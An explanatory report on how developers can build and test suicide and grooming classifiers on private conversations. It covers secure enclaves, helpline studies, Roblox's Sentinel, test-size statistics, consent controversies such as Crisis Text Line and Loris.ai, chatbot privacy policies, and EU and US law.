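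Bao and colleagues go further by keeping the output away from rare texts. Under ordinary differential privacy, a generator might still write a message like Dana's by chance, even without her data, and her coworkers could believe they had found her. To prevent this, the researchers define a text as infrequent if fewer than a chosen number of texts have a similar meaning, and make it very unlikely that any output will resemble an infrequent text. With a threshold of ten, the synthetic data should therefore omit a veiled way of expressing suicidal intent that only three users share.

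For these cases, a developer could add examples written from expert rules, which don't depend on how many users' conversations are in the data. But experts can only describe the kinds of disclosure they already know about, and a developer who hasn't read the real conversations may not notice which kinds are missing.

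## How can outsiders build and test on conversations they may not copy?

Outsiders can work on private conversations inside a secure enclave, a computing environment where approved people can use data but cannot take a copy. They can also get a copy by signing an agreement to protect it, rebuild a dataset from links to public posts, or send their software to whoever holds the conversations. Researchers have used all of these arrangements, but mostly with test sets so small that the results leave a lot of doubt about how well the classifiers work.

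### Inside a secure enclave

MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues (2021), in *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment*, describe an enclave that the University of Maryland and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, built for mental health data. The researchers used it at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, for a shared task, in which many teams work on the same problem with the same data. As far as they knew, it was the first shared task on sensitive mental health data to be run in an enclave.

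Each team signed a data use agreement with NORC, which then issued logins. Team members connected to a virtual desktop and from there to a cluster of rented Amazon computers, where NORC had installed more than 4,000 software packages. Neither the desktop nor the cluster could reach the internet. Researchers couldn't print, take a screenshot, or copy and paste to their own machines.

A person at NORC reviewed everything that went in or out. Incoming code might carry a virus or disable the protections. Outgoing material, such as a table of results, had to meet NORC's general rules and the rules for that dataset.

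This arrangement makes sharing much easier for the data's owner. Qntfy, the company that supplied the posts, signed one agreement with NORC instead of negotiating with 21 teams and trusting the security of each. But the researchers could still read the posts, so Qntfy removed identifying details first. Enclave users must also agree not to try to identify anyone.

A team that wants to take a trained classifier out of an enclave still has to deal with leakage from published weights. Reviewers can check a table of results by reading it, but they can't find a memorised message by reading through millions of weights.

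### What the 2021 teams achieved

The teams had to predict suicide attempts from Twitter posts. Survivors of attempts, relatives of people who had died, and others who wanted to help had donated the posts for research. The donors also answered a questionnaire about past attempts and their dates. The labels therefore recorded real events, unlike the inferred labels common in public datasets.

The dataset began with 3,631 people, 1,613 of whom had attempted suicide. Only 250 of those had a dated attempt, earlier tweets, and a known age and gender. Of these, 68 had tweeted in the 30 days before the attempt and 97 in the six months before. The organisers matched each of them with someone of the same gender and similar age who had tweeted about as often and had no known attempt. They set aside 22 people to test the 30-day predictions and 30 to test the six-month predictions.

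Five of the 21 teams submitted results. The organisers' baseline was a simple statistical classifier that counted words and pairs of words. The table compares this baseline with the best entry for each period, and its counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Period before the attempt | Classifier | Attempts caught | Others wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Baseline | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0.636 |
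| 30 days | UlyaLamia | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 0.692 |
| Six months | Baseline | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 0.710 |
| Six months | ScyLab | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0.815 |

(The paper's conclusion gives the best F1 as 0.823, but in its results that number is an F2 score, which gives recall more weight.)

UlyaLamia classified single tweets and combined the results by voting, while ScyLab used features drawn from psychology. Each team won on one period and fell below the baseline on the other. The methods may suit different periods, as MacAvaney and colleagues suggest, but the differences in results involve only a handful of people. Where UlyaLamia beat the baseline, it caught two more attempts and raised two more false alarms.

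An earlier study that drew on the same donations included 418 people with attempts and reported AUCs of 0.89 for 30 days and 0.93 for six months, much higher than the best AUCs in the enclave, which were 0.74 and 0.84. The organisers warn against comparing the results directly, because the earlier study also included people who had publicly mentioned an attempt.

### What made the enclave hard to use

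Most of the difficulties came from running a contest with a deadline on a system designed for slow, careful work. NORC applied the same procedures it uses for government agencies, so teams waited longer than expected for their accounts. They then all asked to import software at once, and the reviews caused long delays. Some tried to recreate their code by hand inside the enclave, but they couldn't paste it in. Support staff worked in one US time zone, although teams came from several continents. The enclave also had occasional unplanned downtime.

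The organisers had tried to prevent some of this. According to the CLPsych task page, teams could develop their code outside the enclave on a practice dataset, where the task was to find users who had tweeted a depression hashtag. For future projects, MacAvaney and colleagues recommend giving teams much more time to prepare, or admitting them gradually with no common deadline. They gave the 2021 teams several more months of access. Some teams said they were grateful to work with data they couldn't have obtained otherwise.

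A company that opened an enclave to outside researchers could expect the same problems. It would also need to offer powerful language models inside it, since researchers couldn't send conversations to a model elsewhere.

### Agreements and links instead of locks

Later CLPsych tasks let teams download the data under conditions described in *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024). Each team signed an agreement, named its members and stated where it would store the data, then downloaded a password-protected file. The Reddit posts were already public, but the experts' ratings of each writer's suicide risk were not. To protect those ratings, the organisers banned teams from sending any of the data to an outside company's language model. Teams had to run open models themselves, and about half of the submissions used models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

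*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ban. *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (Kim, 2025) describes how one team complied. Every member signed the agreement, and the team kept the posts on a secure cluster at Cornell University, deleted them afterwards, and paraphrased the examples in the paper.

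More teams finished under these lighter rules. In 2024, 15 of 23 registered teams submitted results, and in 2025, 14 of 26 did, compared with five of 21 in the enclave. The tasks differed, so the enclave may not explain the whole gap. Under the lighter rules, though, the owner must trust every team, because an agreement can provide penalties for keeping a copy but can't physically prevent it.

A dataset's creators can also withhold the text and release only links and labels. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) does this for 516 posts from Reddit's suicide forum, which a psychiatrist rated on a four-level scale from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt. Approved researchers receive each post's identifier and rating, and code that fetches the text from Reddit. The code can't fetch deleted posts, so people can withdraw by deleting theirs, but two teams that rebuild the dataset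 a year apart may test on different posts. The identifier also leads directly to the writer's account, so this method limits copying but doesn't make anyone anonymous. It can't work for private chats, which have no public address.

The benefit is that others can check the results, which need checking. Krishnan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives scores for self-harm, was poor at telling the four levels apart. Its F1, averaged over the levels, was 0.395, compared with 0.562 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when given a psychiatrist's definitions. But the same psychiatrist also rated the posts, which probably favours Claude.

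The moderation tool did better at separating the two more severe levels from the other two, with an F1 of 0.860. However, 65% of the posts were severe, so labeling every post severe would score 0.79. On 405 sentences written by a clinician, a third of them severe, the tool's F1 was 0.40 to 0.43, below the 0.50 that labeling every sentence severe would have scored.

### What helplines have measured on their own chats

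Crisis services hold the real conversations that public datasets lack. Two have let researchers train classifiers on their chats, but neither study released the data. Outsiders have to ask for access, so in practice few people can check the results.

*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used chats from SafeUT, a text-counselling app in the western United States. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) used chats from Sahar, an Israeli online service staffed by trained volunteers.

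| | SafeUT | Sahar |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 5,992 | 3,309 |
| Positives | 879 (14.7%) | 312 (9.4%) |
| What counts as positive | Counsellor rated the risk as moderate or higher | Staff involved the police or the child protection bureau |
| What the positives are compared with | Chats rated lower risk | Other chats with suicidal thoughts |
| Classifier | RoBERTa, a language model | Logistic regression on counts of phrases |
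| AUC | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 62% | 49% |
| Precision | 60% | 47% |

The Sahar classifier had the harder task because everyone in its data was suicidal, and it had to pick out those in danger within hours or days. Yet the classifier was much simpler. Experts had listed phrases in 38 categories, such as loneliness and tolerance of pain, and the classifier counted how often each category appeared. The strongest sign of imminent danger was a specific plan with intent to act. But Sahar instructs its volunteers to alert a supervisor when someone discloses a plan, and the supervisor may then call the police. The classifier may therefore have learned Sahar's rules as well as the signs of danger, as Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge.

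For SafeUT, Broadbent and colleagues first trained RoBERTa further on 120,000 of the service's chats to teach it how people write there. They then trained it on 80% of the labelled chats, used 10% to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 10%. A simpler model that counted words had almost the same AUC as RoBERTa, at 0.88, but caught only 40% of the positives at its chosen threshold. It also raised fewer false alarms (2.2% against 7.1%), so its lower recall may partly reflect the choice of threshold.

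Four reviewers reread the 65 chats on which RoBERTa and the counsellors disagreed. They sided with RoBERTa on 15 of its 32 apparent misses and 13 of its 33 apparent false alarms. (The 13 comes from the paper's table; its text implies a higher number.) So some of RoBERTa's apparent errors were probably errors in the labels. But the reviewers didn't reread the chats on which RoBERTa and the counsellors agreed. Both could have been wrong on some of those, and correcting only the disagreements can only raise a classifier's score.

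A chatbot company can't use either result to predict how well its own classifier would work. RoBERTa's input also included the counsellors' messages, and SafeUT's counsellors follow guidelines that recommend asking directly about suicide. A classifier can learn from those questions and from how the counsellor reacts to the answers, but a chatbot may never ask. Positives are also far more common on a crisis line than in chatbot conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were positive, only about one alarm in 116 would be correct at SafeUT's recall and false-positive rate.

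### Sharing the software instead of the chats

A company can publish its detection software and let each platform supply its own examples. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, did this in August 2025 with Sentinel, which looks for grooming and other signs of child endangerment. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported that Roblox was facing lawsuits accusing it of failing to protect children.

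Roblox explains how Sentinel works:

1. Moderators collect messages from confirmed cases of child endangerment. The company also collects ordinary chat from users with a long, clean record.
2. A model turns every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Sentinel turns each new message into an embedding and measures how similar it is to the harmful and harmless examples.
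4. The message gets a higher risk score if it is closer to the harmful examples. Sentinel ignores messages that resemble neither group.
5. Sentinel combines the scores of a user's recent messages and passes suspicious patterns to human analysts.

It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. "Where are you from?" is close to the harmful examples because groomers often ask it, but many children ask it too, so one such message isn't enough to alert an analyst.

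Averaging the scores would let a groomer hide a few dangerous messages among many friendly ones. Sentinel therefore uses skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. The standard formula takes each score's distance from the average, cubes it, averages the cubes and divides by the cube of the standard deviation. If one user sends ten messages that score 0 and ten that score 0.2, and another sends 18 that score 0 and two that score 1, both average 0.1, but the skewness is 0 for the first and about 2.7 for the second. Someone who sent only alarming messages would have no skew, so Roblox also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples overall.

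This method suits rare harms because it needs few examples. Roblox used 13,000 harmful examples to check about 6 billion messages a day. Roblox credits Sentinel with helping to produce about 1,200 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, and with 35% of the cases the company detected in that period. These figures don't give Sentinel's recall or precision because Roblox didn't publish the number of users it flagged or an estimate of the cases it missed. According to the software's documentation, Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), it favours recall over precision because people investigate what it finds.

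Another platform can install Sentinel without receiving any Roblox chats, but it has to find its own harmful examples, which may be difficult for a small company. Sharing the embeddings would not be safe, because in the federated grooming study an attacker could match a third of the text representations to the original texts even after the researchers had added noise.

ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, worked with Roblox on version 2.0 of Sentinel. It is easier to install, shows reviewers which messages led to an alert, and lets platforms measure its accuracy on their own labelled data. Roblox has also published a set of invented chats for testing a different classifier, which detects people asking for or giving out personal information. Anyone can use these chats, although they have the weaknesses of invented data described earlier.

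### How many positives does a test need?

If a classifier catches a share *p* of the *n* positives in a test, the 95% margin of error on its recall is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 positives and 90% recall, the margin is about 6 percentage points. The formula fails for very small tests, where its range can extend above 100% recall, so the table uses the Wilson method, a standard correction. The last column assumes that one conversation in a thousand is positive and that annotators choose conversations at random.

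| Positives in the test | Plausible recall if the classifier catches 90% | Conversations to read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 100,000 |
| 400 | 87–93% | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 1,000,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many positive examples. If developers find those examples with an existing classifier to save reading time, the measured recall will probably be too high.

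By this standard, most of the published tests are small. ScyLab's 11 out of 15 is compatible with recall anywhere from 48% to 89%. SafeUT's test had about 88 positives, which gives a margin of error of 10 points, and the MindGuard test had only about 42 unsafe messages. The CLPsych 2025 test set contained 94 posts by ten people.

Measuring false-positive rates takes large tests too, although harmless conversations are easier to find. If a classifier flags none of *n* harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. ScyLab wrongly flagged one person out of 15, so its true rate could be from about 1% to 30%.

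### Who disappears in a small test

High overall recall can hide poor recall for a minority. Suppose a test has 90 positives from people who write in standard English and ten from people who write in another dialect. If the classifier's true recall is 92% for the larger group and 70% for the smaller one, its expected recall on the whole test is still about 90%. Checking the ten separately may not reveal the problem, because the classifier has a 38% chance of catching at least eight of them, which wouldn't look alarming.

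The existing tests are poorly suited to finding such failures. Only 12 of the 136 people in the 30-day Twitter data were men. The Reddit datasets for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are all in English. SafeUT had no demographic information about its clients, so Broadbent and colleagues couldn't check whether their classifier worked equally well for different groups, and they warn that it might not. Recording people's ethnicity or first language would make that check possible but would also add indirect identifiers to the data.

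Outsiders cannot add missing groups to private data or test the classifier on a neglected group. But helplines could pool results without pooling conversations. If ten helplines each had ten positives in the same language, each could run the same classifier on its own computers and report only how many positives the classifier caught. The combined 100 positives would reduce the margin of error to about 6 points. The helplines would need to agree on what counts as a positive, which SafeUT and Sahar did not. They would also need someone to check the counts before release, as NORC's reviewers do, because reporting one missed case in a small community could identify someone.

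## Did the people in the conversations agree to this use?

The people in these conversations usually agreed only formally, by accepting terms they hadn't read or by leaving a setting switched on. Every way of asking for consent works badly for someone in a crisis. Anthropic's policy lets it train safety models on flagged conversations even from users who have opted out of training. The law sets some limits, tighter in the EU than in the US, but it wasn't written with safety classifiers in mind.

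### Ways to ask someone like Dana

A company that wants to train its suicide classifier on Dana's message about the drug cabinet may already have permission through the terms of service she accepted when she opened her account. Even if she read them, she didn't know what she would later write. People who text a helpline have even less chance to think about the terms, because the link arrives when they are already in trouble.

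An opt-out setting gives Dana a choice only if she knows about it, and she is unlikely to look through the settings before writing about Friday. With an opt-in, the company can't use her message unless she has said yes. This is the clearest kind of permission, but it leaves the developer with the least data. If 5% of users opted in and they were typical of the rest, a developer with 1,000 positives would be left with 50. Asking her in the middle of the crisis would be worse, since the question might make her close the app or think that help depends on her answer.

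The company could ask Dana for consent once she is well. Some emergency medicine trials do this with unconscious patients, enrolling them first and asking for their consent when they recover. But those patients may benefit from the treatment, while Dana gains little from the training. The company would also have to keep her conversation, record that she had been at risk, and send her a message that her husband might open. People who had died or were still too ill to answer would be missing from the data, so the classifier would learn mostly from those who recovered.

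Some people have donated their social media posts for suicide research through OurDataHelps, a project of the company Qntfy. The posts that teams studied in the Maryland enclave were among these donations. Donors can think the decision over, and they know what the research is for. Relatives could also donate the posts of someone who had died, but in that case the writer never agreed. This lack of consent matters more for a private chatbot log, which may contain what the person was hiding from their family, as Sophie Rottenberg's did.

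Donors may also be unrepresentative. Men made up only 9% of the enclave's 30-day sample. Women attempt suicide more often than men, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Researchers can instead ask an ethics board to waive consent. Boards routinely do this for data without identifying details, as Eysenbach (2025) explains in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*. The terms of Talk Suicide Canada, a national helpline until November 2023, let it share such data with researchers who had ethics approval. Castillo, Clarkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* how the helpline's staff prepared conversations with police officers, paramedics and similar workers. Staff removed names, phone numbers, locations and anything that an internet search might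 trace, and left out callers under 18. Seven co-researchers, chosen for their experience of public safety work or crisis services, helped plan the wider project. They could warn the researchers about uses that callers might resent, though not consent on the callers' behalf.

Consent is waived on the assumption that nobody will recognise the writer, but redaction often fails to ensure that for a detailed conversation. Eysenbach points out that many companies have no ethics board to judge the risk. His editorial also cites a 2024 paper in which Herington, Li and Pisani argue that removing identifiers may not justify skipping consent in digital mental health. They ask researchers to be open about how they use the data, let people withdraw, and share the benefits fairly.

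### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line, the US text-message counselling service, is the best-known example of how broadly an organisation can interpret its terms of service. The technology scholar danah boyd, a founding board member, described how this happened in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022).

The service had to store conversations so that people could come back hours later and a new counsellor could take over. It then used these conversations to train counsellors and to improve the software that orders the queue when too many people text at once. That software does much the same job as a safety classifier. boyd thought it was right to use one person's messages without direct consent if this could save someone else, and that it would be unethical not to use them to train counsellors.

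Next, outside researchers worked with redacted conversations under contract, and the board vetted their proposals. The terms of service permitted this, boyd wrote, but "I knew darn straight that no one would read it". Texters could have their data deleted by sending a codeword. The terms mentioned this option, and counsellors learned to explain it to anyone who asked, but texters who had never heard of it wouldn't know to ask.

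The board then let the service's founder start Loris.ai, a for-profit company that planned to sell businesses training based on what the helpline had learned. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in the company. The board gave Loris redacted conversations under an agreement modelled on the one for researchers, though it had refused to sell data outright and wouldn't give Loris full access to the helpline's systems. Some directors hoped the shares would help fund the helpline. boyd voted in favour, hoping that teaching the helpline's skills more widely would mean fewer people needed a crisis line. Loris used the data to train AI for customer service, according to Eysenbach's account of the complaint that followed.

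Tim Reierson, a former Crisis Text Line volunteer, published an open letter in November 2021 arguing that a link to the terms wasn't informed consent. Politico reported on the organization's data sharing with Loris on January 28, 2022, and Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission demanded that it end. Crisis Text Line stopped the sharing within days.

Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* defended the organisation's handling of the data as secure and anonymised, and said that Loris hadn't accessed any since the beginning of 2020. Critics mostly objected to what the data were used for. EPIC (2022), a US privacy group, had supported academic research on redacted data, but thought that commercial use crossed an ethical line however well the data were scrubbed. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* called the focus on identifying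 details a distraction. It asked readers to imagine texting the helpline and being told in the reply that their conversation would help a for-profit company build a product.

The same test works for a safety classifier. A company can't treat people's silence as agreement if it expects them to leave once they are told plainly how it will use their words. Some texters would probably let their messages be used to build software that finds other people in danger, but not a customer service tool. Eysenbach suggests that Crisis Text Line's main mistake was to overlook this difference after telling people that it would never share data commercially. A study in 12 European countries found that people generally distrust commercial uses of health data more than pure research. That study wasn't about helpline texters, and a chatbot company's suicide classifier doesn't fit neatly into either category,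 since it protects both users and the company's business.

Crisis Text Line asked Loris to delete the data, added a short summary to the top of its terms, and promised to look for better ways to ask for consent without stopping anyone from reaching a counsellor. *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* reported that boyd wrote on Twitter, "I was wrong when I agreed to this relationship."

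### What chatbot companies do with flagged conversations

Anthropic used to train its general models on consumer users' chats only if the users opted in. It announced a switch to an opt-out in August 2025, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to untick a setting to refuse, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025).

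The exception for flagged conversations is older than that change. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from that February, already allowed the company to train its trust and safety models on these conversations. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page still online in August 2026, has almost the same wording. In the May 2026 privacy policy, the exception explicitly applies "even if you opt-out", according to a copy held by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The version dated September 10, 2026 still had the exception, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

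It is less clear whether a conversation that triggers Claude's helpline banner counts as flagged for safety review. Anthropic's retention rules refer to chats flagged as violating its Usage Policy, and someone who tells Claude that they want to die hasn't necessarily violated that policy. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company advises people to be careful about sharing medical information, but a person in crisis may not be able to ask for help without sharing it.

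OpenAI also trains on consumers' chats by default. Anyone can opt out, but *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that this protects only new conversations. OpenAI's general guide to consumer data lists four reasons why staff may read chats. One is to improve OpenAI's models, "unless you have opted out", with no exception mentioned for flagged conversations. But opting out doesn't end the monitoring. *Transparency & content moderation* describes using classifiers and human reviewers to find violations, and the *Europe privacy policy* allows OpenAI to monitor any content to prevent misuse. It is unclear whether that permission covers training the classifiers.

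Google is the most explicit about classifiers. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its reasons for processing chats. If users turn off the Keep Activity setting, Google doesn't train its AI models on their future chats unless they send feedback. It still uses those chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. The notice doesn't make clear whether that protection includes training safety classifiers on those chats.

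| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety use after a user refuses training | May train safety models on flagged chats | Monitoring and human review | Protective use, including human review |
| Chats the user deletes | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats already reviewed by people stay for up to 3 years |
| Chats the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No fixed period given | 18 months by default |
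| Chats kept for safety reasons | Up to 2 years if flagged as violations, and up to 7 years for the scores | No fixed period for banned content or accounts | 72 hours with Keep Activity off, and up to 3 years if reviewed |

*How long do you store my data?* gives Anthropic's retention periods. If Dana's conversation did count as a violation, Anthropic could keep a score marking it as dangerous for five years longer than the text itself. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic separated flagged text from the user's ID before training on it but could reconnect the two to enforce its rules.

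### Should a flag override a refusal?

The argument for the exception is that opt-outs would remove the conversations a safety classifier most needs, and might remove more of some kinds than others. Suppose a service has 1,000 positive examples, 700 plain and 300 veiled. If 80% of the people who speak plainly allow training but only 20% of the others do, the developer keeps 560 plain examples and 60 veiled ones, and the veiled share falls from 30% to under 10%.

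The developer might not notice the damage. If the classifier catches 95% of plain statements and 50% of veiled ones, its true recall is 81.5%, but a test on only the people who agreed would show 90.6%. These numbers are invented, and the people who refuse may be much like everyone else, but a developer who never looks at their conversations has no direct way to find out. There is also an argument from fairness, since people who opt out still get the helpline banner that other people's conversations helped to build.

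However, the exception removes protection where people who refuse training probably want it most. It can allow training on a conversation about suicide while still protecting one about recipes. It also covers many conversations flagged by mistake. If 30% of users had opted out in the worked example at the start, the exception would cover 3,267 of their conversations, and 2,997 of those would be false alarms.

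The exception also helps less than it seems to, because it doesn't cover the positives that the current classifier misses. The false alarms are useful as near misses, but a developer can find many near misses in conversations from users who haven't refused.

The exception is easier to justify for someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, because that person has broken the rules and endangered others. Without the exception, they could avoid contributing to the classifier by changing a setting. A suicidal person has not broken the rules or endangered others, but a policy that treats both as "flagged" gives them the same protection.

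### People who can't agree, and people who change their minds

Dana's message is also about her husband and children, but a setting in her account doesn't let them agree or refuse. Anthropic has a "Non-User Privacy Policy" for people who don't use its products, but Dana's husband can't object to a conversation he doesn't know about. Requiring everyone's consent would be worse in some cases, such as a grooming chat, where the abuser could block the use of the evidence.

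Parents normally give consent for their children. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission to use ChatGPT. Parental consent doesn't work for a child who tells a chatbot about abuse by that parent, since asking the parent to approve the training would reveal what the child said. Leaving out everyone under 18, as Talk Suicide Canada's staff did, avoids this problem, but the classifier would then have no examples of how minors write about suicide.

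People who agree may later change their minds. If a Claude user turns off the training setting, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats for future training, but the data remain in models it has already trained and in training runs that have begun. In its statement about Loris, Crisis Text Line similarly asked the company to delete the data but didn't mention any models built from them.

Withdrawal is more practical for a safety classifier than for a large chatbot, because a small model costs less to retrain without the withdrawn conversations. But anyone with copies of the old and new versions could compare their scores on a particular conversation and perhaps work out that its writer had withdrawn. If the developer uses private training, each new run also adds to the privacy loss of everyone whose conversations remain in the training data.

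### What the law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Google and OpenAI both rely on "legitimate interests" when they use this data to improve their models. This basis doesn't require consent, but the company has to weigh its interests against the user's, and the user can object.

To use health data, a company also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent or research that EU or national law provides for. Legitimate interests aren't on that short list. A conversation about suicidal thoughts nearly always reveals something about the writer's health, so the legal basis for using ordinary chats isn't enough on its own. Another exception covers protecting somebody's life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might justify an attempt to rescue Dana, but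 it would be hard to apply to training a classifier on her message.

None of this applies to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that whether data is anonymous can depend on who has it. Redacted conversations may therefore be personal data for the company that holds the users' accounts, but not for an outside researcher with no realistic way to identify the writers. It is harder to argue that a long, detailed log is anonymous for the researcher, because an AI agent that can search the web might be able to identify the writer.

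A trained model can fall under the GDPR too. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, whether by attacking the model directly or through ordinary queries. Regulators judge each case separately. A classifier that only triggers a banner has a stronger claim to anonymity than one with published weights, and a developer could support that claim with membership inference tests or a differential privacy guarantee.

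US law leaves more gaps. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that process data for them. They can share records freely after de-identifying them in one of two ways. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, and most dates and places, as long as they don't know that what remains could identify someone. The list doesn't include ordinary facts such as a job or a separation. Alternatively, they can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA doesn't cover general chatbots that people use on their own, so it requires neither method for those conversations.

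Washington and some other states have passed laws on health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for residents of these states, covers any information from which someone could infer a person's health. It allows Anthropic to use this data to investigate violations, but to improve services only "in an aggregated form". This seems to restrict training on individual crisis conversations more than the general policy does. However, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the health policy as applying to people who connect outside health apps, which would exclude most users in crisis.

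The Federal Trade Commission can also act when a company misleads people about their data, and the remedy can extend to models trained on that data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos.

Grooming detection faces additional rules in the EU, where the law protects the confidentiality of messages between people. A temporary exemption let messaging services voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse, including grooming, and lawmakers first extended it to April 3, 2026. Without an exemption, a service generally needs either a national law that permits scanning or the consent of the people in the chat, which a groomer is unlikely to give. These rules matter mainly to messaging apps, because a conversation with a chatbot has only one human participant.

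Grooming chats may also contain sexual images of the child. Possessing such images is a crime in the US, with no general exception for training a classifier. Online services must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and, since 2024, must preserve the reported material for a year. They may keep it longer to help prevent child exploitation, but they can't pass it to an outside developer as training data. Chat text is easier to keep, although some countries, including Canada, also ban certain written material.

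A court can override an agreement between a user and a company. In the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. That duty ended in September. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds and proposed to hand over only the relevant conversations. The judges didn't require users' consent. They found that de-identification, the limited size of the sample, and a court order restricting who could see the logs together gave users enough protection.
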